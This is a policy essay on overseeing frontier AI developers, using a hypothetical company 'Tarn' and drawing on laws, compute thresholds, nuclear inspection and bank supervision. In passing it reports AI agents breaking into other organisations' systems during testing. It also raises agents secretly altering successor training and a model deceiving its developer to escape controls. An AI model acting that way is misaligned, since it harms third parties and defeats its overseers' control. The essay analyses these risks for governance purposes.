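Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the recipients included OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents had broken into other organisations' systems. Both had volunteered documents, but the AI Office judged them insufficient. In late November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the Commission was still questioning the two companies.

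The AI Office has about 125 staff, according to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*, so it will have to choose which answers to follow up. Associated Press' *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reports that the office may interview company staff during investigations. Even with a legal right to test a model, authorities can face delays when another government controls its export. The EU waited months to test Anthropic's Mythos because of American export orders.

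### Models that never leave the company

The break-ins by models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all happened during testing. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that legal experts question how far the EU's powers extend to testing. The EU AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are put on the market (IAPP, *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*). Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, and three other lawmakers conclude that the rules don't cover testing. A Commission spokesman replied that the Commission can enforce the law "starting from the testing phase" if a loss of control affects the EU's internal market.

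The Commission's reading seems strongest for a model Tarn intends to sell in Europe, because Tarn must announce such a model as soon as it knows the run will pass the threshold, and Article 55 covers risks from development. It is much weaker for a model Tarn builds only to help create its successor. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) says the exception for purely internal use doesn't extend to systemic-risk models, but that view rests on the Act's preamble, which can't override its articles.

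The European Commission also applies the duties when a company uses a model for internal processes essential to a product or service for others. Tarn could argue that its coding agents do research, and the Commission could reply that Tarn's next product depends on them. Until a court decides, it will be unclear whether the Act covers the 180,000 chips that run Tarn's agents.

### The federal reports that the United States gave up

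For almost 15 months, the United States had a reporting rule closer to the register and account that a compute body would need. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required companies to tell the government about current or planned training above $10^{26}$ operations, how they protected the model's weights, and the results of testing the model with simulated attacks. Anyone with a large enough computing cluster also had to report it, whatever they used it for.

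In September 2024, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed requiring companies to report quarterly on training runs above $10^{26}$ operations and on clusters that could in theory perform more than $10^{20}$ operations per second, which takes about 100,000 H100s. The reports would cover plans for the next six months, and the bureau could follow up with questions. Tarn would have had to declare its training run and its largest data centres, but not the total hours its chips worked or its thousands of experiments below the threshold.

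President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 (Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*), before the bureau had finalized its rule. The White House accord of 2026 is voluntary and replaces neither duty.

### What the states require

California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, including later fine-tuning, and puts heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, including how they use their models internally. The law defines catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. About every three months, they must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary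 of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use.

This is the closest any of these laws comes to requiring regular reports on work like that of Tarn's agents, but Tarn makes the assessment and the state reads only a summary. Developers must also report critical incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are at risk. This duty is narrow too, because most types of critical incident involve death or injury. The one exception is when a model deceives its developer to escape its controls, outside a test designed to provoke such behavior, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. It is unclear whether the break-in at Hugging Face would qualify.

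The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a developer's failure to follow its own published plan. The law's reach into Tarn's routine work therefore depends partly on what Tarn promised. If Tarn's plan says an engineer will review every change its agents make to training code, Tarn can owe a penalty for skipping a review. A violation is much harder to prove if the plan promises only "appropriate oversight", which gives Tarn's lawyers a reason to keep it vague.

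New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version that the legislature passed in 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amended version follows California's law instead and drops that ban, along with the state's power to judge releases. The California, New York and Illinois laws use the same definitions and thresholds, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). New York also makes large developers register, name a contact and help pay for the law's administration, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026).

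Illinois's SB 315, which also takes effect on 1 January 2027, adds annual audits by an outside auditor. The audits begin a year later, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The auditor checks whether the developer complied with the law, and the developer publishes a redacted report. Developers must report a critical incident within 72 hours, or within 24 if someone could soon die or suffer serious injury, according to the Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen’s landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* puts the maximum penalty at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Either amount is less than a day's revenue for a company of Tarn's size.

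Two other California bills concern private reviewers. As introduced in 2025, SB 813 would let the attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI developers, and certified developers would gain some protection from lawsuits. AB 1405, as introduced, would create a public register of AI auditors and set rules for their conduct. Neither bill would require Tarn to hire an auditor. In July 2026, Cooley found no audit requirement in California's or New York's frontier law.

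| Law | What the authority sees | When it acts | What it must judge | What it can order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Notices and documents, and the model itself during an evaluation | From the notice onwards | Whether the developer has reduced the risks enough | Safeguards, limits on sale, recall, fines |
| California SB 53 | Published plans, incident reports, summaries of internal risk | Mostly afterwards | Whether the developer kept to the law and its plan | Nothing itself, but it can seek penalties |
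| New York RAISE Act, from 2027 | Much the same, with registration | Mostly afterwards | Much the same | Much the same |
| Illinois SB 315, from 2027 | Much the same, with audit reports | Afterwards, with yearly audits from 2028 | Much the same, with an auditor's help | Much the same |
| Executive Order 14110, revoked | Large runs and clusters, security and test results | Before and during a run | Little beyond whether reports were complete | More information |

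### A threshold as a filter

In *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation*, Heim and Koessler (2024) recommend using compute thresholds, such as $10^{25}$ or $10^{26}$ FLOP, as an "initial filter" for deciding which models need closer scrutiny, not as the point where a model becomes dangerous. Compute is a crude guide to what a model can do, and a cruder one to how much harm it could cause. But a regulator can estimate it cheaply before training begins, outsiders can check it, and a threshold does not affect small companies. Tests would then determine which safeguards a model above the threshold needed. If a law requires precautions on the basis of compute alone, the developer should be able to drop them once tests show they aren't necessary.

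Pistillo and colleagues likewise call the threshold a trigger for scrutiny, not an end in itself. They add a use that comes closer to treating compute as evidence of danger. If someone sued Tarn after an accident, a court could consider the size of the training run when deciding whether Tarn should have foreseen the harm.

The EU's rule mostly works as a filter, since developers can contest the presumption and the Commission can designate smaller models. The state laws are more rigid because Tarn can't exempt its model, trained with $1.04 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP, by arguing that it is harmless. But these laws mostly require disclosure, so covering a harmless model burdens its developer less.

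California's governor vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, in 2024. He objected that small models can also be dangerous and that the bill's compute threshold might give the public a false sense of security. Heim and Koessler don't treat every model below such a threshold as safe, and they would leave narrow models to other laws.

A fixed threshold is also likely to cover more companies over time. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* cites a projection that the number of models above $10^{26}$ FLOP will grow from a handful now to about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. Heim and Koessler see a reason to lower the threshold, because better algorithms make smaller runs more capable, and a reason to raise it if evidence shows that models above it are harmless.

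They advise counting only the main training run, because later training usually added about 1 percent to the compute and at most about 14 percent in the largest case they knew of. But in the earlier example of Tarn's model lineage, reinforcement learning and updates make up almost a quarter of the total. The EU and California count this later training, and counting it now seems the better choice.

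Under the treaty that Scher and colleagues propose, the threshold is itself the rule, so an official could stop once the run was measured. If the threshold is only a filter, officials must still assess the models that exceed it. The more closely a law follows Heim and Koessler's advice, the more it needs people who can evaluate models and judge safeguards. Those people might examine only a few models a year, though, so a filter doesn't by itself require anyone to watch Tarn's daily work.

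### Regulating the company instead

Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025) that the law should focus on the large companies developing the most powerful AI rather than on particular models. The law would cover companies based on something like their total spending on AI research. Regulators would no longer have to decide where one model ends and another begins, or keep revising a FLOP threshold as training methods change. They could also examine company-wide dangers, such as weak security or careless use of unreleased models.

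The technical case for this has grown since then. *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) describes "non-model gains", which are improvements in what AI can do without a better underlying model. These gains can come from letting a model compute for longer on each task, connecting it to tools, or giving it access to restricted data. With one technique of the first kind, a 4-billion-parameter model matched OpenAI's much larger o3-mini. Tarn could release a model that passed every test and then make it far more capable by giving it better tools, without adding to its training compute.

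Most of the paper's co-authors work at Google DeepMind, which any such law would cover. They want rules for companies to supplement the rules for models, not replace them, because the underlying model still limits what anyone can build on it.

A rule that applied to companies would suit Tarn's weekly operations better than one that applied to individual training runs. Most of the 580,000 chips that do research or run agents work on jobs that are each too small to reach a threshold, but all of the chips belong to the company. The rule would also apply between training runs, so a regulator could ask about the agents at any time. The regulator would naturally examine how Tarn controls access, reviews its agents' work and responds to alarms, which would move its role towards supervision.

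A law's test for whom it covers doesn't determine what powers it gives the authority. All three state laws combine a compute figure with a revenue test, and they mainly require plans and reports. A law based only on companies could require just as little, while a law based on models could let the authority place inspectors at every training run.

A new developer with billions from investors but no product could train a model as large as Tarn's and escape the states' heavier duties, because it would have little revenue. A test based on research spending would cover that developer, but it might also cover a large company that spends heavily on AI without building anything near the frontier. Keeping a compute threshold as well would exclude that company, though the regulator would still have to count compute.

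### Who counts and who supervises

None of these authorities is limited to counting compute. The Bureau of Industry and Security would have come closest, since it would have listed large runs and clusters, but companies would also have reported on their security and test results. The EU and the states use the developer's own compute figure, then focus on the model or the safety plan. None of these laws creates a register of all Tarn's chips or compares declared jobs with total capacity. If Tarn left out a run, official records would not show the gap, and officials would have to learn of it from an employee, perhaps through the AI Office's whistleblower tool.

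None of them supervises daily work either. In the earlier example, Tarn's agents begin rewriting its training software. California might read about it in the next quarterly summary, if Tarn considered it a catastrophic risk. From 2028, an auditor under the Illinois law might find, months later, that Tarn had ignored its own rules about agents. The Commission could demand employee-level access and interview the engineers, but only once it had a reason to investigate. By then, the changes might already be part of the next model.

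The Commission could move closer to supervision without a new law. Article 92 lets it hold a "structured dialogue" with a developer about internal testing and safeguards before it requests access to a model, and doesn't limit how often. The Commission must state the purpose of each request for access, which restrains it somewhat, but the size of its staff probably restrains it more for now.

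## Limits on inspection in nuclear safeguards and banking, and their use for compute

A small staff does not reliably limit what an authority can inspect, because a government can hire more people. Nuclear inspectors and bank examiners work under written limits, and both professions have had decades to learn which limits work in practice.

### Counting nuclear material

The International Atomic Energy Agency checks that countries that have promised not to build nuclear weapons aren't diverting material from civilian plants to make them. Most of this work is bookkeeping. INFCIRC/153, the IAEA's model agreement from 1972, divides plants into material balance areas, which are zones where inspectors can determine how much material enters and leaves. The operator's books show how much uranium or plutonium should be in the zone, and a physical stocktaking shows how much is there. The difference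 is the material unaccounted for:

$$\text{unaccounted for} = (\text{opening stock} + \text{additions} - \text{removals}) - \text{measured closing stock}$$

After checking the books and taking its own measurements, the agency states this amount along with its margin of error.

The aim is to detect the diversion of a "significant quantity" in good time. For plutonium the agency sets this at 8 kilograms, roughly what a first bomb would take. At a large plant, measurement alone can't be that precise. Suppose a plant handles 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and its measurement error has a standard deviation of 1 percent, or 80 kilograms. If inspectors accept one false alarm in 20 yearly balances, they will raise an alarm when 132 kilograms appear to be missing. They would have a 95 percent chance of detecting a diversion only if it reached about 263 kilograms, or 33 significant quantities.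 This is why INFCIRC/153 supplements material accounting with seals and cameras.

Accounting for the developer Tarn's computing would require about as much precision as accounting for the plant's plutonium. A hidden run of $10^{25}$ FLOP would take 0.08 percent of Tarn's yearly capacity, and 8 kilograms is 0.1 percent of the plant's plutonium. Chip-hours are easier to count than plutonium, which sticks to the inside of pipes. But an inspector can weigh plutonium again a year later and can't remeasure a computation after it has finished. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative adds that a person in the same room as a computer can learn essentially nothing about its computations without special tools. A compute-governance body would therefore depend more than nuclear inspectors do on records that the machines made at the time.

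Inspectors don't have to prove what became of missing material, because the agreement covers diversion to weapons "or for purposes unknown". A compute body could adopt the same rule. It would then need to show only that Tarn couldn't account for the missing hours, not that Tarn had used them to train a forbidden model.

Under paragraph 4 of the IAEA model, the agency must avoid "undue interference" in peaceful nuclear activities, particularly in the operation of facilities. Later paragraphs set specific limits. On routine visits, inspectors may go only to agreed "strategic points" and read the accounting and operating records. They may not operate the plant or give its staff orders, so they must ask the operator to open a valve, for example. The agency may require only the minimum information it needs, and must be willing to study sensitive designs on the state's premises instead of taking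 them away. A state can also ask for a special material balance area around a commercially secret process, so that inspectors can measure what goes in and out without watching the process. Tarn could ask for the same treatment for its research cluster.

INFCIRC/153 also puts a ceiling on routine inspection. For a reactor or a sealed store, the yearly maximum is a sixth of an inspector's working year, or 50 days. For other large plants that handle plutonium, or uranium enriched to more than 5 percent, it is

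$$30 \times \sqrt{E} \text{ inspector-days}$$

where $E$ is the larger of the plant's stock and its yearly throughput, in kilograms of plutonium or an equivalent for uranium. The 8,000-kilogram plant could receive at most 2,683 inspector-days, or about nine full-time inspectors. Because of the square root, a plant with four times as much material gets at most twice as much inspection. If a compute law followed this pattern and allowed 20 inspector-days a year at a company with 10,000 chips, Tarn's million chips would bring at most 200.

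Under an earlier set of IAEA rules, the agency could ask a state to halt a reactor or other principal facility only if its Board, which consists of member states, explicitly decided to. The agency's inspectors check accounts of nuclear material, which can be accurate even when a reactor is badly run. National regulators, not the IAEA, judge whether a reactor is safe to run, and the US regulator keeps its own inspectors at every nuclear power plant.

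### What Iraq kept off the books

After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, people asked whether IAEA inspectors would have noticed if Iraq had misused it. Americans who had recently served as inspectors said they could examine only what Iraq had declared. *INFCIRC 153 After 25 Years* objects that this limit contradicted the safeguards agreement, which covers all material in a country's peaceful nuclear activities and so gave inspectors a wider legal right than they exercised.

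After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors uncovered an extensive secret weapons programme that they had almost entirely missed on yearly visits to Iraq's declared sites, according to the Congressional Research Service's *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements*. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha, a site the inspectors already visited.

The agency's members responded in 1997 with the Model Additional Protocol. A state that accepts it must describe all aspects of its nuclear fuel cycle and give inspectors broader access. According to an IAEA account, the main aim was to provide assurance about undeclared activities as well as declared ones. Inspectors still can't go wherever they want. In the United States, the U.S. Code requires the government to give a location's owner or operator written notice before inspectors get this broader access.

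After the worst failure in the history of safeguards, in Iraq, the protocol widened the search for hidden activity by changing where inspectors could go and what they could ask, but it still didn't let them run a plant. That is encouraging for anyone who wants a narrow compute body. However, a body allowed to visit only Tarn's registered data centres would repeat the mistake made in Iraq. The body needs some power to enter unregistered buildings, even if it may only count the chips there.

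### Settling payments and examining banks

When a customer of one American bank pays a customer of another, the Federal Reserve can settle the payment by moving money between the two banks' accounts on its own books. Before the payment becomes final, the Federal Reserve checks that the paying bank has enough money or credit, but it doesn't review whether the bank has lent wisely.

Federal law lets bank examiners look into all of a national bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. At the largest banks, examiners may work on site for much of the year. They read loan files and judge whether borrowers will repay, and their agency can order a bank to end a dangerous practice.

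Silicon Valley Bank shows why banking needs both payment settlement and examination. On 9 March 2023 its customers withdrew $42 billion, and the payment system moved the money as it should. The bank failed the next day. It had put too much into long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose, and nobody could have learned that from watching its payments settle. Examiners had noticed trouble, and the Federal Reserve's own review later counted 31 unresolved warnings, but supervisors hadn't forced the bank to act in time. Wide access is of little use to an authority that hesitates to give orders. Examiners couldn't take over settlement either, because a payment needs an answer within seconds and judging a bank's loans can take months.

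A supervisor's order can also disrupt settlement. In June 1974, German authorities closed Herstatt Bank after other banks had paid it German marks but before it had paid them the dollars it owed. Something similar could happen in a market for compute allowances. If Tarn sold 79 million hours of its allowance and a supervisor then suspended Tarn for unsafe conduct, the buyer should keep the hours, or companies would stop trusting the account.

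Some central banks both run payment systems and supervise banks. The European Central Bank runs T2, a large payment system, and supervises the euro area's biggest banks. The 2013 EU regulation that made it a supervisor requires supervisory staff to be organised separately from staff who do the bank's other work, with separate reporting lines. The Federal Reserve keeps the managers of its payment services out of bank supervision.

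In both cases, the separation does not extend to the top governing body. The European Central Bank's Governing Council can object to its supervisors' decisions, and the Federal Reserve's Board of Governors is responsible for both jobs. Some information also has to pass between the two sides, because a bank that starts making payments late may be running out of money.

For compute, the banking precedent suggests that the office keeping Tarn's account should settle it by published rules, without waiting for anyone to judge Tarn's conduct. A supervisor with separate staff and a separate legal power should judge that conduct. A gap in the account could be a reason for the supervisor to ask questions, as a late payment is in banking.

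### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismographs couldn't always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so each side would need to visit the sites of some suspicious tremors. According to War on the Rocks, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year and the United States asked for seven. The two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures and the wording of the treaty. The treaty they signed later that year didn't ban underground tests.

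Invented numbers can illustrate the dispute. Suppose there are 50 unexplained tremors in a year, five of them are secret tests, and inspectors choose sites at random. Three visits would have a 28 percent chance of finding at least one test, and seven would have a 55 percent chance. (Real inspectors would do better by choosing the most suspicious tremors.) A seismologist can improve these odds, but whether 55 percent is enough depends on how much harm a few hidden tests would do and how much a government minds foreign inspectors visiting seven times a year instead of three.

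The visits themselves were a concern because inspectors could use them to spy. Two arms-control scholars, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, explain why some weapons are easier to inspect than others. A missile silo is large, fixed in place and easy to recognise. A fermenter may be producing beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and the plant around it may be full of trade secrets unrelated to weapons. War on the Rocks places AI data centres between the two, since they are easy to see but the same chips may serve customers one day and military programmes the next.

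Even totals can help a spy, because a series of them could reveal how often a developer starts new experiments, and the pattern of breakdowns could show how reliable a country's computing is. If Tarn's research hours dropped every spring and a new model appeared a month later, its rivals would soon learn to predict its releases. The inspected side also has to consider what an adversary with better tools may learn from the same data in ten years.

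Governments and researchers are now having the 1963 argument about AI. In September 2026 David Sacks, a senior AI adviser to President Trump, said of China that "we don't have trust and we can't verify", as Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026) reports. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that the United States and China could verify a slowdown with methods available now. It proposes "Whole-Lab Inspection", in which American and Chinese inspectors work inside AI companies, move widely around the premises, and can read internal messages and work logs. If the proposal is at least partly right, Sacks is wrong that verification is impossible. But he could still reasonably refuse the proposal, because an inspector who can read every message at Tarn will learn much more than whether Tarn has kept an agreement.

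Chinese and Western researchers addressed this question together on 24 November 2026. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) discuss how to turn the goals of AI governance into concrete, checkable claims. They describe three complementary approaches to verification, based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure, and say that some of the available mechanisms are more mature than others. They conclude that finding practical arrangements acceptable to both countries will take more research and testing, as well as discussions with public authorities and industry. Compute governance therefore still has no agreed equivalent of three visits or seven. But their emphasis on checkable claims favours a body with a narrow remit, because "this cluster did less than $10^{25}$ FLOP of training" is much easier to check than "this company acts responsibly".

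### Looking deeper only after a discrepancy

INFCIRC/153 lets the agency seek a special inspection, with access to other places or records, if the state's explanations and routine visits don't give it adequate information. The agency must consult the state first. Tarn's version might also work in steps. If more than 5 percent of a week's hours were unexplained, the body could read the job log for those hours. If the log didn't explain them, it could visit the machines. It could ask for the code only after that visit.

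The trigger is hard to set because a level that avoids frequent false alarms also leaves room for undeclared work. Suppose Tarn's weekly gap averages 3 percent of capacity when it declares all its work, with a standard deviation of one percentage point. A 5 percent trigger would then raise about one false alarm a year, which both sides could accept. But Tarn could add undeclared work each week until the gap was just under 5 percent. On average it would hide 2 percent of its capacity, or about 175 million chip-hours a year, enough for two runs of $10^{26}$ FLOP.

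The body could catch this by checking the yearly average, which would be close to 5 percent when it should be close to 3. Tarn's best way to avoid detection would be to exaggerate its breakdowns from the first week, so that the body never learned what the gap is when Tarn reports honestly. Comparing Tarn with other developers of its size, if there are any, would help.

Some dangers, including unregistered chips and incidents like the break-in at Hugging Face, never produce a discrepancy. A sensible rule would also allow deeper access when an employee or another company provides credible evidence. Someone would then have to decide what counts as credible, and a body that wanted more access could set a low standard.

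The inspected party can refuse a special inspection. In 1993 the IAEA asked for one in North Korea after the agency's measurements didn't match the amount of plutonium the country had declared. North Korea refused and announced that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A company can't leave the legal system of the country where its data centres are, so special inspections should work better for a national compute body than for an international one.

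### Letting an intermediary see the details

An intermediary could examine Tarn's records and tell the compute body only whether Tarn had complied. The intermediary could be an accounting firm or a program like those proposed for the sealed cluster. In the version Lawfare describes, the body also receives proof that Tarn used the right program and data. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative says chips such as Nvidia's H100 can already do this on a limited scale for computations that aren't very sensitive. Extremely sensitive computations would first need serious investment in data-centre security.

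Whoever builds the intermediary may be able to corrupt it. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) points out that jointly developed infrastructure could contain backdoors. A human intermediary may have simpler weaknesses, such as wanting to keep Tarn as a client.

The body can also defeat the purpose of an intermediary by asking too many questions. A single yes-or-no answer reveals little, but the answers to twenty well-chosen questions can identify one possibility in a million. If the body asked whether Tarn's run was above $10^{26}$ FLOP, then whether it was above $1.1 \times 10^{26}$, and so on, it would soon know the run's size almost exactly. The law should fix the questions and how often the body may ask them.

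If the intermediary reports that Tarn broke the limit and Tarn denies it, a court can't settle the dispute from the intermediary's "no" alone. Somebody will have to examine the details, so the rule can keep Tarn's secrets from the body only while Tarn passes the check. A judge sitting in private with a technical expert would be better suited to this than the compute body's own staff.

### Limiting what the body may do with its data

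The IAEA must protect industrial secrets and may share what it learns only with its Board and a few officials. It may publish summaries only if the Board decides to and the states directly concerned agree. Tarn would want a similar promise, with a ban on using its records for taxes, immigration checks or trade policy.

The history of payment records shows how such a promise can fail. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury secretly began using legal orders to obtain records from SWIFT, a private network that banks use to send each other payment instructions, and searched them for terrorist financing. Newspapers revealed this in 2006, and the United States and the European Union agreed on limits in 2010. Part of the difficulty is that most people would support the Treasury's purpose. A government that wanted Tarn's logs during a national emergency would probably also have a good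 reason, and legislators could change the law to let it have them.

The compute body protects data better by not collecting it than by promising not to use it. INFCIRC/153 requires the state to keep records for at least five years, and the agency examines them in that state. The compute body could likewise leave the detailed logs with Tarn, keep only their hashes, and delete its working copies after closing the year's account. This would protect Tarn from leaks at the body, but not from a court order sent to Tarn. Old cases would also be harder to reopen if a hidden run came to light years later.

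According to War on the Rocks, inspected parties should be able to confirm what inspectors have collected, kept and passed on. For Tarn, that could mean letting its lawyers read a log of every query the body made. The log would show whether an official had searched for something unrelated to compute, but not what officials had worked out from the totals they were entitled to see.

### Separate arms for counting and supervising

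A government could have one body both count compute and supervise developers, with separate staff for each job, as the European Central Bank does for monetary policy and banking supervision. The counting staff would have access to the compute hours, and the supervisors would have access to the agents' transcripts and the safety records. The two groups would share only specified facts, such as an unexplained gap in the hours or a list of clusters that run agents.

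A shared director could undo the separation by asking both arms for all their information. A director who prefers one arm could also undo it more slowly, by letting the other's budget shrink until its staff have to borrow people and files from the preferred arm. The separation would also fail if Tarn's allowance covered only capabilities research, because the counting arm would probably need the supervisors' judgment of each experiment before it could finish its count.

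Two institutions with separate laws and separate heads would be harder to merge quietly. This is closer to the nuclear arrangement, in which the agency that counts plutonium and the regulator responsible for preventing meltdowns have different directors. Having two institutions costs more and slows the response to an emergency, but for a company of Tarn's size the extra cost would be a small part of the expense of oversight.

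### Appeals and expiry dates

Under INFCIRC/153, most disputes can go to three arbitrators, whose decision binds both sides. A state can't use arbitration to contest a finding by the Board that the agency can't verify that no nuclear material has been diverted. If the Board decides that an action is essential and urgent, it can call for it without waiting for a dispute to end.

The timetable would be too slow for AI. Each side has 30 days to name an arbitrator before the other can ask the president of the International Court of Justice to appoint one, and choosing the chairman can take another 30. If Tarn could keep training during its appeal, a 30-day run would be over before the tribunal met. If Tarn had to stop, a mistaken order could delay its model by two months.

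A better rule would let a correction to the account wait for the appeal, because the body can deduct the hours later. An order to stop a run would take effect immediately but lapse after, say, five days unless a judge confirmed it. The body could defeat this protection by issuing a new order each time an old one lapsed, or by keeping its reasons secret, which would leave Tarn unable to answer them on appeal.

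Expiry dates apply the same idea to the body's powers. The power to read code, for instance, might end after three years unless the legislature voted to renew it. In American surveillance law, such votes seem to have been a formality in some cases and a real check in others. Congress renewed the power to collect foreigners' communications under section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act in 2012, 2018 and 2024, but it let another power, under section 215 of the Patriot Act, lapse in 2020.

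Letting a power expire is riskier when developers can stockpile the resource it covers. Tarn could comply for three years while buying chips and preparing data, then start a huge run the day after the power expired. The basic register of chips should therefore be permanent, and only the more intrusive powers should expire. A legislature could also require the body to report how often it had used each power and what it had found, because a power that nobody has needed for three years is hard to justify.

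### When the state is the danger

These rules matter most under a government that wants to use the compute body against a company it dislikes. AI Futures Project thinks the ideal is probably risk-based regulation, in which the government caps each company's risk as estimated by several outside assessors. But it calls such regimes "more sensitive to government malice" than uniform rules about compute. A compute cap applies equally to every frontier company, and a company is either over the cap or under it, so others could more easily catch an official who took a bribe to ignore a breach. If an assessor says that Tarn is too dangerous, Tarn has no way to prove that the judgment was biased.

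Bank supervision gives some support to this worry. For years American supervisors could criticise a bank for its "reputation risk", and bankers complained that examiners used the phrase to make them drop lawful customers in unpopular businesses. Federal supervisors abandoned the concept in 2025. Examination reports are confidential, and even the banks may not publish them. This protects bank secrets but also made the complaints hard to check. Tarn would face the same problem if its risk assessments were secret.

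AI Futures Project would average the assessors' estimates, giving each assessor the same weight for every company. This would prevent a government from relying only on whichever assessor is hardest on Tarn, but not from replacing an assessor. Suppose the ceiling is a 1 percent risk a month and five assessors estimate Tarn's risk at 0.5, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 1.1 percent. The average is 0.8, so Tarn passes. If the government replaces the most lenient assessor with one who says 3 percent, the average rises to 1.3 and Tarn fails. The median would rise only from 0.8 to 0.9, so it would be harder to rig, though a government could still get the result it wanted by replacing three assessors.

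A government could also use uniform rules to punish one company, though AI Futures Project writes that it has "no way" to do so. Suppose one of Tarn's rivals relies on a chip that counts as 2.3 H100s. If the body raised the rating to 2.5, the rival's declared use would rise by almost 9 percent without any change in its work. The body could also set the cap at a level that only Tarn exceeds, or inspect Tarn every month and its rivals once a year. Still, a rating table and a cap are public, so Tarn's lawyers could compare them with the technical evidence. A rigged count generally leaves more for a court to examine than a biased opinion does.

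The main objection to confining the body to compute totals is that it may certify dangerous conduct as compliant. Tarn could keep within its allowance, account for every hour and pass every inspection while one of its agents was secretly altering the training of the next model. AI Futures Project itself accepts that compute is an imperfect stand-in for risk. It notes that a constant limit on research compute gains most of its extra time while models are less capable, although the time would be more valuable later, when they are more dangerous. And if a company catches its model trying to make its successor loyal to itself, the urgent need is to take that model out of use, but a body that sees only compute hours wouldn't know to order this.

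This is a serious objection to relying on a compute body alone, but a weaker one to keeping that body's powers narrow. Tarn should worry most about misuse by an authority that could both declare it dangerous on a matter of opinion and switch off its chips. If a separate regulator makes the judgment, and needs a judge's approval for any stop longer than a few days, a hostile government would need the cooperation of two institutions and a court. Someone who thinks an AI disaster is close may find this too slow. They would have to show that a combined authority would act faster, and Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors were slow to act even though they had all the access they needed.

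The narrow body can at least avoid giving false comfort. The IAEA states its technical conclusion about a balance area as an amount of missing material with a margin of error, which is hard to mistake for a statement that the plant is safe. The body should likewise give Tarn a certificate that lists the hours counted, the hours unexplained and the margin of error, with a plain statement that nobody has assessed the work itself. The certificate should not include the word "compliant", which Tarn would no doubt like to advertise.
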